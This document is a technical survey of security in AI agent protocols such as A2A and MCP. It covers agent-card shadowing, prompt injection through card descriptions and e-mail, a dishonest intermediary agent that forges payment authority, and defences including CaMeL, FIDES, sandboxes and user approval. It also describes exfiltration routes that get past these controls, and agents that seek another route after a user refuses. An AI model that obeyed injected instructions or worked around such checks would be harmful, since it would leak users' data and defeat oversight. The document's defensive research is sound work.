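The Linux Foundation reports production use of A2A in several industries (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Few agents are publicly discoverable. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards (*We Have All the Cards*, 2026). Lane checked 20,185 working web hosts from a catalogue of programming interfaces and found 65 providers with cards (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026). Neither count measures total use, because companies that use A2A internally or only with known partners don't need a public card.

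Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards met version 1.0 of the specification. That figure is unreliable, because Lane counted the "supportedInterfaces" field as an error even though version 1.0 requires it.

### Copied cards and exaggerated claims

An attacker can copy a trusted company's agent card and change only the address that receives the tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes this attack, known as shadowing, and another that puts a prompt injection in the card's descriptions. The second attack resembles tool poisoning because the client's model reads the card before choosing an agent.

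A2A uses digital signatures to protect against altered cards. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference, and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address in the card. A2A added a field for signatures in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check them.

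Signatures on agent cards are optional. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes signing a card and checking a signature as separate features that developers must each switch on. An impostor can also sign a card with its own key. Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A2A has no standard registry for clients to consult.

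A genuine agent card can still contain false claims. Lotfi and colleagues found no way in the specification for others to confirm an agent's skills. An agent could claim expertise in tax returns, receive people's financial records and send back invented figures without causing a protocol error.

Some real cards contain mild forms of this. Two annotators read Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' 310 cards and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included, among ordinary marketing, an instruction for models to recommend that agent first. The annotators judged only the text, not how the agents behaved. Their criteria also covered unsupported performance claims, so some of the 27 suspicious cards may be no worse than normal advertising.

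A client could have a separate language model screen each card, but the results depend heavily on the model. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%). Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, too many for automatic decisions. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them. They based those attacks on the same ten types they had designed the screening to detect, so it might catch fewer attacks of other types.

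There seems to be no public record of an attack through A2A with a known victim. Ghumare calls the two card attacks "field cases" but names no victims. The closest evidence is a controlled test by Deshmukh and others, cited by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, in which altered cards redirected agents to an attacker's address.

### A payment through three agents

Suppose the user in the invoice example asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill, up to €120. The assistant delegates this to a bookkeeping firm's agent, which checks the invoice and delegates the payment to a payment company's agent. Each agent signs in to the next with an ordinary access token.

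| Recipient | What the sign-in establishes | What the recipient still has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping agent | The assistant may use the bookkeeping service | The user wants this bill paid, for at most €120 |
| Payment agent | The bookkeeping agent may request payments | The request began with this user, the payee and amount are within what the user allowed, and nobody has already used the approval |
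| Assistant, when the result returns | The reply came from the bookkeeping firm's server | The payment happened and went to the right company |

The payment agent has the hardest job because a harmful request can look legitimate. The bookkeeping firm may have hundreds of customers and a single token that permits payments for all of them. If the firm's agent makes a mistake, or a malicious invoice misleads it, the payment agent still receives a valid request from a recognized caller. This is the confused deputy problem with an additional agent between the user and the payment agent.

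Permissions should only shrink along a chain. If *P*₁ is what the user allowed the assistant to do, and *P*₂ and *P*₃ are what the bookkeeping and payment agents may do for this job, then

*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁

The payment agent can't check this from the bookkeeping firm's token, which contains neither the user's limit nor the assistant's request.

The A2A specification requires servers to authenticate every request according to their declared requirements, but leaves the logic for authorising requests "implementation-specific". Lotfi and colleagues note that authentication covers one connection at a time, so the original user's identity isn't passed along the chain of agents. An intermediary could collect credentials that others forward to it, and the agents after it would have no standard way to tell whom it was acting for.

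That is one of eleven weaknesses the study found in version 1.0.0 of A2A. Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to turn the specification into 929 statements, and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the map for ways to defeat the protocol's own security goals even when everyone follows the rules and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses the system reported. The remaining eleven are gaps in the rules, though a careful developer can close some of them in software. The researchers reported the two most serious to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

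A2A does let the payment agent go back to the user. It can mark its task as needing authorisation, and the bookkeeping agent and the assistant can pass that request up the chain. According to Ghumare, the credential should return to the payment agent by a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read it if it came back the same way. An approval also must not carry over automatically to later messages in the task. The user still has to rely on the explanation they see, which a dishonest bookkeeping agent could change on its way up. It would be safer for the payment company to show the user the payee and amount directly.

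### An experiment with a dishonest intermediary

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a chain much like this one. A client program started a health insurance claim, which passed through agents for the patient, the hospital and the insurer. They extended A2A so that a protected record of what the patient's agent had authorised travelled with the claim, and each sender signed its own request.

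The system rejected 14 of the 15 attacks tried, which included impersonation, altered amounts and reuse of an old request. In the attack that succeeded, the hospital's agent gained an extra permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but didn't check whether any agent had more authority than the one before it. The test covered one component in isolation, and an outsider would have needed the system's secret key to use the flaw against the whole chain.

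The hospital's agent did have that key, because all the agents used one shared key both to create records and to check them. Any agent that could check a record could therefore also forge one. In a separate test, the hospital's agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and produced a new record that passed verification. The usual remedy is a public-key signature, which only the patient's agent can create but everyone else can verify.

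The checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit them. But Donno and colleagues tested them on one computer with invented data and a fixed chain of known agents, so the results don't cover the harder case in which agents choose their partners as they go.

### Comparing four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) makes a wider comparison, covering MCP, A2A and two other protocols for communication between agents, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats and record them in documents that other agents can reuse. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, an identity that the agent proves with a cryptographic key without depending on one central authority.

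The researchers adapted a risk assessment method from the US standards agency NIST. They listed twelve weaknesses, four each for set-up, operation and updates, and scored every protocol on each one. Likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) could each be 1, 2 or 3, and the risk was

*R* = *L* × *I*

A result of 1 or 2 counted as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. No protocol had low risk at every stage. MCP and Agora did worst, with high overall risk in both operation and updates. A2A had medium risk in operation. ANP did best at set-up, with low to medium risk, because its identities depend on keys.

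All 48 ratings in the paper are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs and are "not based on empirical incident data". Small differences of opinion can change a weakness's risk level. For example, if the impact is 2, raising the likelihood from 2 to 3 moves the weakness from medium to high risk.

The paper's only experiment tested tool-name collisions in MCP by counting how often a client used the attacker's tool instead of the genuine one. A client that took the first match used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials or in none, depending on which server came first. A client that chose at random between tools with identical descriptions used the attacker's tool 52 times out of 100. These results follow almost entirely from the selection rules, since a random choice between two tools should be wrong about half the time. Because the experiment covered only MCP, it also doesn't support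 the ratings of the other three protocols.

Some of Anbiaee and colleagues' reasoning about A2A also conflicts with its specification. They say that agent cards are not cryptographically signed, although A2A had supported signatures for about seven months by then. Their concern about tampering still applies to unsigned cards. More seriously, they rate A2A's risk as moderate largely because OAuth and limited tokens contain the damage from an attack, but A2A doesn't require OAuth. A card can specify a simple API key instead, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe authentication itself as optional. Anbiaee and colleagues also say elsewhere that A2A tokens typically grant more than an agent needs. The moderate rating therefore fits a well-run deployment, but a careless one could be as exposed as anything they rate high.

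### InterSAGE

In August 2026, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, proposed a set of protections that would work alongside MCP, A2A and ANP. It has four layers:

- Identity. Each agent has a credential that separately identifies its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems can't pass off different code as the original.
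- Discovery. Every skill or tool an agent advertises comes with a signed credential from its supplier. The credential is tied to that agent, so another agent can't copy it.
- Trust negotiation. The developer sets the widest permissions an agent can ever have, and each later stage can only reduce them.
- Accountability. The agent's actions go into a signed log in which each entry depends on the previous one, so later changes are detectable.

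The third layer adds the check that Donno and colleagues' prototype lacked. In the payment example, it would prevent the bookkeeping agent from giving the payment agent more authority than the bookkeeping agent had received.

Nobody has yet shown that InterSAGE works in practice. Zou and colleagues call their work a "positioning paper" and leave security proofs, speed tests and deployment results for later. They compare the design's features with those of more than 50 earlier efforts, acknowledge that each part has precedents, and claim only the combination as new. The real incidents they mention, such as ClawHavoc, involved malicious skills and exposed assistants rather than one agent deceiving another.

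The design also depends on parties that it can't make trustworthy. The kernel, a protected part of the agent's system, has to keep the signing key safe, since anyone who controls the key could sign false log entries. Suppliers have to issue accurate credentials. A careless or dishonest supplier could vouch for a skill that doesn't work, even though the paper says an agent "cannot advertise skills it does not hold". Each client also has to determine which suppliers to trust, much as it does with signing keys on agent cards.

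Even if permissions shrink correctly at every step in the chain, they only set an upper limit on what an agent may do. If the user approves a payment of "up to €120" without naming the electricity company, a hostile invoice could lead the bookkeeping agent to send €119 to a stranger with every signature still valid.

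## Which checks can stop a harmful action as it happens?

To stop that €119 payment, something has to check the payment itself before the money moves. James Anderson described the properties such a check needs in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which introduced the idea of a reference monitor. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

- The system invokes it on every access, with no way around it.
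- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

A language model can't meet the last condition, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible input. A model that reviews another model's actions may still be a useful filter, but filters can fail badly, as the guardrail in the MCP-TDP tests did.

Suppose the user in the invoice example also lets the assistant send e-mail. While looking for the electricity invoice, the assistant reads a message in which a stranger tells it to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model proposes an e-mail call that would do this. The token is genuine and permits sending, so the mail server would normally accept the call.

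### Host, gateway or server

The check could sit in the host, in the mail server, or in a gateway, a service between clients and servers that inspects, permits, refuses and records requests. Each has different information:

| Place | What it has | What it lacks | How a call can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the model's context and every proposed call | Knowledge of what the server's code will do | The agent uses another program, for example by running a command |
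| Gateway | The caller, the tool, its inputs, and the results from all servers behind it | The user's request | The host connects directly, or uses a local server that needs no network |
| Server | The token, the exact inputs and its own data | The conversation and the other servers | Another service gives access to the same data |

Only the host can compare the forwarding call with what the user asked for. A company may still prefer a gateway, which can apply one set of rules to every employee's assistant, whichever host the employee uses. But a gateway is a reference monitor only if the company blocks every route around it. The NSA describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution with them.

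Under MCP's July 2026 version, a gateway no longer has to parse the body of each message to find out which tool a client is calling. Web requests must now repeat the method, such as "call a tool", and the tool's name in two headers, the short labelled fields that come before the body. A server can also mark particular inputs, such as a region or a customer number, for the client to copy into headers.

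The headers must match the body because a gateway may read the headers while the server reads the body. Otherwise, a caller could "show a gateway one request and the server another" (Model Context Protocol, *StandardHeaderValidator*). For example, a gateway might allow what looks like a mail search while the server carries out a deletion. Any server that processes the body must therefore reject a mismatch. Older servers don't compare the two, so Model Context Protocol's proposal introducing the headers advises gateways that enforce policy on copied values to check the protocol version and refuse requests that use older versions.

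A matching header is only an accurate copy of what the caller sent. The maintainers' release announcement says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the proposal forbids gateways and servers from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions. For instance, a customer number in a header may come from a model that has just read a hostile message, so the server has to check the number against the caller's permissions.

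Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* suggests that a gateway can refuse a call based on the headers alone, but should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. In the mail example, the headers would show only that the assistant is trying to send mail, while the recipient and the bank statement would be in the body.

### Rules for each call

The simplest check is a fixed rule about tools and their inputs, such as "send mail only to addresses in the user's contacts". Ordinary code can enforce it, so the check doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

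Progent, a research system, checks each call against such rules, and an update can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, cite its results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking and travel tasks and places prompt injections in the data they read. With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without it, presumably because an agent that ignores an injected task is more likely to finish the user's.

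That is a small drawback for a large improvement, at least against a fixed set of attacks on an older model. But the rules are hard to write. A rule that allows e-mail only to existing contacts would stop the bank statement from being sent, but it would also block a first e-mail to a new plumber. Allowing any recipient would remove the protection.

### Asking the user

The host could instead show the user the proposed e-mail and wait for approval. In principle this is the best check, because the user knows what they asked for.

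*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested asking for approval before consequential actions on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. The agent completed all of them with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, so this approach need not mean asking constantly. However, the approvers were simulated, and the results on fatigue depend on assumptions about how quickly people become careless. Changing those assumptions changed the ranking of approval policies.

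Real users seem to face many more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For instance, a prompt might show a command that runs a script, but not what the script contains.

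The 80 cases show that some people turn prompts off and that doing so can lead to harm. They don't show how common automatic approval is, because people who report a problem are not a random sample of users. They also don't measure how often people who leave prompts on approve something harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A host that learns from those approvals could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

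According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer to asking the user is often a model that reviews actions automatically, and users may have little or no control over it. Claude Code's auto mode is one example. Automatic review isn't subject to fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

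A user's refusal may not stop a harmful action either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents then look for another way to finish the job. If the user refuses to let the agent e-mail the bank statement, the host also needs to catch an attempt to put it in a calendar invitation.

### Confirmation in the middle of a call

Sometimes the server is better placed than the host to prompt the user. A database server can work out that a query will delete 4,000 records, but the host has only the query. Earlier versions of MCP let a server prompt the user during a call, but the server had to keep a connection open while it waited for the answer. Since July 2026, the client instead resends the call with the user's answer attached, as in the Supabase example.

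This lets servers that keep no record of a connection ask for confirmation too. Because the second call arrives as a separate request, it also becomes more important for the server to check that the query it runs is the one the user saw. Otherwise, a client could get approval to delete one record and then send a query that deletes them all.

Even a correct implementation wouldn't help much with the bank statement unless the mail server had a rule for when to prompt the user. The server can't see the conversation, so the rule would have to be general, such as prompting before every message to a new address.

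### Sandboxes and the routes around them

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever the model outputs. The NSA recommends sandboxing every tool. Sandboxing is the strongest control for a local server that might be malicious or badly written, but many useful tasks involve sending something out of the sandbox.

Singh and Srinivasa measured this drawback with a coding agent that read a project's files and, in some tasks, uploaded a status report to an approved service. Text hidden in the files was meant to make the agent change protected files or disclose a secret. They judged success by the resulting files and messages, not by what the defences recorded.

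A sandbox with no network access prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only six of eight harmless runs in a small trial and 12 of 24 in a larger one. All the failures were on tasks that needed an upload, so the completion rates depend mostly on how many of the chosen tasks used the network.

The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that sent the secret to that same service, because the rule checked only the destination of each request, not its contents.

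Another rule blocked any message containing a complete line from a protected file. All the harmless tasks still worked, but two attacks in the larger trial got through because they sent a secret without the rest of its line. In another small test, the program accepted only an exact, pre-approved report. This stopped the attack in both runs but rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. Once the program ignored formatting differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still rejected the attack.

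These were small experiments on one model, and the attacker did not adapt to the defences. The result about destinations should still apply widely, because it follows from what the rule checks. A sandbox does not protect the bank statement, because the mail company's own server sends the message over a connection the assistant needs for its ordinary work.

### Controlling where data can flow

Data-flow defences track where each piece of information came from and who may receive it. They don't rely on recognising hostile text, which an attacker can always reword.

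Many of these defences build on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this into a program. In the invoice example it would work roughly as follows:

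1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts a due date and creates a calendar event.
2. An interpreter, software that runs the program step by step, calls the mail search and keeps the results out of the privileged model's context.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns a date.
4. The interpreter records that the date came from the mailbox. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and where they came from, then allows or refuses the call.

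The stranger's message can change the date but can't add a step that forwards mail, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the message. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

If the user's task does involve sending e-mail, the attacker may not need to add a step, only to change the recipient or contents of an e-mail the program already sends. CaMeL relies on its policies to stop this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that each policy checks a single call when it happens, so it can't directly express a rule about a sequence of calls.

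The original CaMeL study, as Singh and Srinivasa cite it, reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found higher costs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models:

| CaMeL in the banking tests | Harmless runs completed | Successful attacks |
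|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| Policies on | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | 0 of 588 |

The policies removed the few remaining attacks but almost halved the useful work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the attacker. Garby and colleagues calculate that in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a step that the program for the user's task would never contain, so the two-model design should defeat it without any policy. In the other 47, an attack could succeed within the user's own plan, and an attacker who knew the plan could probably do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

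Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For example, the interpreter marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the step leaves it unchanged, even though the lack of a change can also reveal the secret. The researchers' own system has a computer-checked proof that it tracks these flows of information correctly. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

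In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planning model had explicitly marked the file as trusted because the task was impossible otherwise. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

### Labels on data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, takes a more flexible approach. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them are. Its permitted readers are the people who could read every source:

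*R*(result) = *R*(source 1) ∩ *R*(source 2) ∩ … ∩ *R*(source *n*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an employee, Alex, whose assistant answers e-mail. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both messages has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. This works even though nobody attacked the agent and Marco's question was innocent.

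The main problem is that labels spread. Once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted message, all its later actions count as untrusted and the policy may block them. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, a quarantined model can extract it in a restricted form, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for an instruction.

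When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with suitable policies, it stopped every attack. Without policies, some attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. With policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Without policies, hiding data in variables reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Careful handling of labels can therefore let an agent complete some tasks that strict policies would otherwise block.

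*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a smaller test of two data-flow policies against a prompt injection designed to make an agent e-mail out private data. The attack succeeded in none of five trials with either policy, and in all five when the agent had only a written warning. The policies increased average running time from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but both policies clearly did better than the warning.

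### Data-flow defences with several agents and in products

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database, another summarised the results, and a third sent messages. Hostile text from the database couldn't change what the first two did. But the second agent put its summary inside the instructions for the third, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and e-mailed private data to the attacker.

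Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. The researchers compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, making 949 attacked runs per model for each design:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
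| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two newest models had little room for improvement here because these attacks rarely or never worked on them. But the Shade results showed that a model can resist a fixed set of attacks and still fail against a stronger attacker. The main reason to use CaMeL despite its drawbacks is that its structure provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

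The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data policies, so the figures exclude the further loss that Garby and colleagues found.

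CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted. A poisoned description therefore goes straight to the planning model, which could write the attacker's step into its program. For MCP, these defences need a separate check on the descriptions, such as the comparison and renewed consent described earlier for plugins.

Microsoft has begun to put labels into products, releasing FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's MCP server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both is not allowed to post publicly, a rule that would have stopped the 2025 disclosure of private repositories.

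"Private and trusted" is a simplification, since people also paste outside text into private repositories. Support in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent is experimental and covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to propose a common format to the MCP community.

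### Audit logs

An audit log records what an agent did and for whom. If an agent forwards a user's bank statement to a stranger, the log can't stop it, but it may let a security team prevent another leak and work out what the stranger received.

The NSA found that many MCP implementations log little or nothing. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, and sending the records to the organisation's existing security monitoring. MCP's July version sets a convention for carrying a trace identifier, so that a company can match a host's record of a call with the server's. It also deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favour of general-purpose tools.

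A useful log records what the mail server sent as well as what the host or gateway decided. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a control can record a block while the data still gets out by another route, and their own detector missed three disclosures in which the secret was encoded. These logs contain private data, so they need protection too.

### Did the July redesign weaken these checks?

The maintainers presented the July version mainly as a way to run MCP on ordinary web infrastructure. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it. The maintainers also argue that an explicit handle for stored data works better than a session hidden in the connection, because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it between tools.

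In September, Kale replied that the redesign "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". A company that used to inspect a connection when it opened now has to check every request. Kale lists several other duties that fall to developers:

- They must check that a handle belongs to the caller.
- They must tie long-running tasks to a user's identity, since there is no session to tie them to.
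- If they support MCP Apps, an extension through which servers supply interactive pages, they must stop attackers from storing hostile scripts in those pages. The host displays each page in a restricted frame, which limits the damage.

Kale is right that careless developers can now make new mistakes, but it is less clear that the protocol enforced much before. A session showed that two requests belonged together but didn't show that the user wanted either. The requirement to check a token's audience, which Kale also lists, dates from June 2025. A reference monitor has to check every access, so a company that inspected only the start of a session already had a gap in its checks.

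The redesign's new headers also give gateways more information to inspect. But network tools still can't detect many of the new weaknesses, as Kale warned. For example, a header can name the tool, but it doesn't show whether the handle in the body belongs to someone else.

### What the NSA, the Coalition and SMCP recommend

The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI agree on most of the basic safeguards, including sandboxing, input checks and logging. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building many of these into the protocol.

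| Subject | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | SMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Separate trust zones for agents, plugins and users | Agent identity and secure delegation | A registry of verified users, agents and tools, which authenticate each other |
| Altered messages | Signatures with expiry times | Cryptographic checks, including proof of what software is running | Signed responses |
| User approval | Criticises current practice but has no recommendation devoted to it | Lists approval fatigue as a threat and calls for better interface design | Policies can require extra verification |
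| Outgoing data | A filtering proxy or data-loss prevention software | Access control, sandboxing and guardrails | A sensitivity level on every call |
| Logs | Exact inputs and identities, sent to existing monitoring | Logging and governance | Signed entries linked across a whole task |

The NSA's advice suits an organisation that has to secure existing MCP software, because a network team can add a filtering proxy without changing the protocol. The Coalition for Secure AI focuses more on people and warns that users who approve by reflex can undermine the protection approval is meant to give.

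SMCP, a more ambitious design, would require every call to state who delegated the job, how risky it is and how sensitive the data are. A policy engine would permit the call, refuse it, or permit it with conditions such as masking some data. Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and a table matching 26 risks to the design's components, which is weaker evidence than attack tests.

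The delegation record would not help stop the statement from being forwarded, because it would correctly show that the user had delegated work to the assistant. SMCP would stop the call only if the agent labelled the statement as sensitive and a policy restricted where sensitive mail could go. Hou and colleagues' design also ties this security information to sessions, which MCP has since removed, so it would need some changes to fit the current version.

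### The forwarded bank statement

Here is how each control would handle the stranger's request, if the user had asked only for the invoice's due date:

| Control | Would it stop the e-mail? |
|---|---|
| Authentication and signed messages | No. The genuine assistant makes the call |
| Short-lived token | No, because the attack happens while the token is valid |
| Token without permission to send | Yes, but the assistant can't send any mail |
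| Gateway that reads only headers | Only if it blocks all sending |
| Rule limiting recipients | Yes, if the stranger's address isn't on the list |
| User approval | Yes, if the user reads the prompt and notices the address |
| Sandbox | No. The mail company's server sends the message |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Yes, because finding a due date doesn't require sending mail |
| Policy on data flow | Yes, if the statement's label excludes the stranger |
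| Audit log | No, but it would show what happened |

If the user instead asks the assistant to answer every message that arrived today, a CaMeL plan has to include sending mail, so the attacker may be able to influence a reply without adding a step. The recipient rule, user approval and the data-flow policy can still help.

The attacker could also ask for a calendar event that invites an outside guest and includes the bank statement in its description. Neither a token without permission to send mail nor a rule about mail recipients would prevent this. The data-flow policy would, but only if it treated the event's guests as readers of the description.

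None of these controls would help if the stranger sent a convincing fake invoice with the wrong due date. The assistant would read the date and add it to the calendar, as the user asked.
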